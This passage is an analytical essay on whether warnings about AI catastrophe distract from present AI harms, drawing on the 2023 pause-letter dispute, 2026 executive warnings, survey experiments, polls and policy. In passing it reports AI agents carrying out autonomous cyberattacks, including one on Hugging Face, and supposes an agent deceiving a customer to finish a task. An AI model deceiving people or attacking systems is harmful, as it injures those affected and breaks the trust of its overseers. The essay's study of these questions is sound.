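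Evidence could in principle settle the questions in the two factual rows. Researchers can study whether courts and banks that depend on AI can still work without it, and whether keeping trained staff makes a difference. No experiment or better forecast will show whether a life without influence is a loss, or whether present victims should come first, so officials have to argue openly for their answers.

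The effect of counting future people depends on the chance of the handover, which changing one assumption at a time does not show. At a 1% chance, counting them leaves the order unchanged, but at one in a billion, counting 10¹⁶ future people moves the handover from last place to first, because its expected loss rises from $80,000 to about $100 billion. The duty to future generations therefore affects the ranking most for people who think the danger is tiny. Christiano thinks a takeover could come within a year, so for him the people alive today are reason enough to act.

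## Whether attention to catastrophe takes attention from present harms

Critics of catastrophe warnings argue that attention, money and political effort are limited, so the warnings leave less of each for the people AI is already hurting. An official can rank the slow handover first and still want the police to check face-recognition matches properly, but these critics doubt that people give both their attention in practice. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the critics' case the "distraction argument". They describe the result as "deferred justice", because victims of unfair systems have to wait until someone has dealt with a speculative danger.

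Attention to catastrophe could take attention from present harms even if catastrophe deserves to be ranked first. To establish that it does, a critic has to show that present harms get less attention than they would without talk of extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tests whether such talk causes several effects that critics attribute to it. For example, critics blame it for hype and investment, but the paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and people then worried about where faster development would lead. The paper gives more credence to the charge that technology executives distract from current harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

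### The dispute in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Within days, Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors on that paper (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They named worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

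Apart from the question of scarce attention, they also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do, so people trust the output too readily and blame the machine for what its builders did.

In May, after Geoffrey Hinton began warning publicly about AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to concentrate on today's problems instead of science fiction. *Nature* published an editorial in June, and the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reproduces two objections from it. The first is that the image of an all-powerful machine drives countries to compete, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that this image lets a small, uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. *Big bang, low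 bar*, a reply to the editorial, points out that the question had by then reached the White House and Downing Street, and opposes setting it aside.

*Nature*'s two objections concern who gives the warnings and how companies use them. Both could be valid even if the warnings took no attention from present harms.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

Within a few days in September 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies called for slower development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote of "serious" risks, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI could go "very badly", and Elon Musk pointed to his 2014 warning that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reported that the statements followed a safety researcher's resignation and the disclosure of several autonomous cyberattacks, including one on Hugging Face. The analysts it interviewed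 disagreed sharply about the danger. Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that existential risk got more media hype than its likelihood justified.

Critics had more reason to distrust talk of catastrophe once the warnings came from tech executives. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing convenient, because opposition to data centres was growing and some schools were banning AI from classrooms. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Timnit Gebru told Democracy Now! in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that executives present faulty systems as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves, so that they can avoid liability under existing laws.

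Others repeated the older complaint about exaggeration. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that AI is doing harm and poses many real risks, but argues that the constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse.

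The executives' motives matter less here than the effect of their warnings. They may profit from a warning that is true, and a self-serving warning may not distract anyone. Lennard's own evidence counts against the distraction claim, since opposition to data centres and classroom AI grew during three years of talk about extinction. The charge of exaggeration is also weaker for hacking than for medicine. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were both highly capable and unreliable, so a company that warns about its models' power may be describing the same fault Gebru complains of.

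### What the survey experiments found

The most direct test of the distraction claim is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. A second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in writing quality.

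Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating. The adjusted *p*-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
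|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
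| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted people, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. Six of the seven rose, though mostly by amounts that could easily be chance. The other fell by 0.42 points in the second experiment, but this drop narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The text of the article therefore reports no *consistent* evidence of distraction, a more careful claim than the one in its title.

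The headlines did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. This slightly supports the complaint about exaggeration, although nobody checked whether these readers would also trust a chatbot more.

Participants rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, whereas a parliament with time for only one AI bill has to choose. Participants also read a handful of headlines once, which is very different from three years of news coverage. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more accurate in saying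 that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Which harms the public puts first

Opinion polls also suggest that the public still has present harms in mind. Which harm comes first depends heavily on the question, as four surveys that asked about several concerns show: Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026), an Anthropic survey described in The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*, a Fox News poll reported in Balara's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026), and Travis M.'s study in *What’s scaring people about AI?*.

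| Survey | Question | Highest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, May 2026 | Are you at least somewhat concerned? | Misinformation 86%, job loss 82%, bias 81% |
| Anthropic, in The Decoder | What do you worry about? | Job loss 64%, losing the ability to think for oneself 56%, misinformation 52% |
| Fox News, in Balara | Does AI hurt or help? | Hurts privacy 63%, hurts job creation 56% |
| Travis M. | How worrying is each of 16 issues? | Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control |

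Fear of job losses is near the top of three of the lists and is growing. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Gallup (2026) also found rising concern about jobs.

Two polls followed the executives' warnings in September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted development slowed but not stopped. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. The first answer also covers catastrophes, such as a terrorist using AI to make a weapon, so the 52% doesn't measure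 concern about present harms alone. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives is a better measure. It was 53%, much the same as in March, which suggests that alarm about survival had not displaced everyday worries.

Extinction may not hold people's attention well enough to compete with present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about it have failed to produce lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They report that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote before the events of 2026, which may have made catastrophe easier to imagine.

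### Researchers, money and laws

Institutions have limited money and time, so it is more plausible that catastrophe would distract them from present harms than that it would distract people answering a poll. Roytburg and Miller studied researchers by sorting 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to identify papers on *safety* (subjects such as loss of control and deception) and *ethics* (subjects such as bias and accountability). They classed 2,874 papers as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and only 609 as mixed. The near-equal totals don't suggest that safety has crowded out ethics, although a six-year total could hide a recent shift.

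They then mapped who writes with whom, and found that 83.1% of the ties between authors joined people from the same community. This figure probably exaggerates the split, because authors are labelled by the papers they have written, so two people who write most of their papers together will usually get the same label. The gap is milder on a second measure. Within five co-author links, an author in one community can reach 16.9% of the other, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random.

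The few links between the safety and ethics communities also look fragile because they depend on a few people, though most of this dependence has little to do with the divide between the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the communities, and they would lie on 53% if authors were labelled "safety" or "ethics" at random.

The study covers co-authorship but not citations, so it cannot show whether the two communities read each other's work. Their separation also does not show that one takes resources from the other. If few people move between the fields, many who now study deceptive models might never have studied biased ones.

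The same doubt applies to money. Much of the private funding for research on catastrophe has come from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar. If they had not funded this research, they might have paid for work on pandemics or malaria rather than on the present harms of AI. In November 2023, on the day Britain opened an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI, ten foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI in the interests of workers, consumers and marginalised groups. The summit may have helped attract that money, or the foundations may have planned to give it anyway.

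Government bodies offer the best evidence for the distraction claim. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would not focus on bias. The International AI Safety Report also dropped bias, among other subjects, from its 2026 edition. Roytburg and Miller had already accused such reports of largely neglecting bias, a charge that was unfair to the 2025 edition they cited but fits the 2026 edition better. The harms set aside were mainly unintended ones, and both bodies still address some present harms that people cause deliberately. The British institute gained a team on criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child abuse, and the 2026 report still covers fraud and deepfakes.

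Legislators have addressed both kinds of danger at once. In autumn 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk, and two weeks later signed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to guard against suicide and self-harm. Europe's record is more mixed. The EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules but not the duties for the most capable models, so victims of unfair hiring software must wait longer for protection. Fear of extinction does not seem to have caused the delay, however. Officials justified it by citing late technical standards and the cost to business, and the same amendment banned nude-image apps.

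### Measures that serve both aims, and where they compete

In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argue that work on AI's present problems could also help prevent extinction. One reason, from Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, is that ordinary harms may weaken a society before a shock. A more practical reason is that both camps often ask for the same rules. The 2023 pause letter called for outside audits, liability, and watermarks on synthetic media. Gebru and colleagues had recommended such watermarks two years earlier.

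*Incident reporting* helps address both present harms and catastrophic risks when the same fault causes small harms before large ones. An agent that deceives one customer to finish a task gives an early warning about agents that run a power grid. But the two aims can require different reporting rules. A system that covers only incidents with at least 50 deaths would miss the false match and the voice fraud, while one that collects every bad answer could make it hard to find the near misses that matter most for preventing a catastrophe. A duty that applies only to developers would also leave out many present victims, however low its threshold, because a developer may never hear of a wrongful arrest.

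*Outside testing* needs independent experts with access to the models. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Roytburg and Miller suggest joint tests that check whether a model both resists attempts to break its safeguards and treats different groups of people fairly. They add that safety researchers' methods for examining a model's inner workings could help auditors find bias. But some questions need separate tests, so a regulator with a fixed number of testers has to choose between auditing police stations to see whether officers check a match before making an arrest and running laboratory tests to see whether a model can design a pathogen. The camps also disagree about publication. Gebru and colleagues want companies to disclose their training data and model designs, which would help auditors but might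 also help someone trying to copy a dangerous model.

*Liability* does more for present victims. If the person jailed in Case 1 can sue the software company as well as the police, that person gets compensation and the company has a reason to warn its customers. Large firms could also afford to repay the $150 million that the voice fraud took. They could not pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit deters them less as the possible damage grows beyond what they own, and no court would remain after human extinction. Compulsory insurance would cover some of the shortfall, but not all of it. The two aims would clash directly if a law protected companies from lawsuits in return for following a plan against catastrophic risk, because present victims would lose compensation for the sake of a precaution that mainly protects other people.

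The sharpest competition is over limits on release. Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the 2023 pause as common ground between the communities, but the reply from Gebru and colleagues shows that some leading ethics researchers had a low opinion of it. Holding back a model that is good at hacking could prevent the blackout, but it would not affect the face-recognition software that police already use or the voice-cloning tools that criminals have already copied. Keeping powerful models inside a few companies would also increase the concentration of power, which Gebru and colleagues count among the present harms.

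A limit on release helps present victims when it holds back the product that is hurting them, as with the nude-image apps. Limits on data centres might help both people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe. The residents whose protests Lennard describes object to local damage, and if they stop enough construction, developers will have less computing power to train the models that Amodei, Altman and Musk say are arriving too quickly. But the developers could still build in places where residents have less say.
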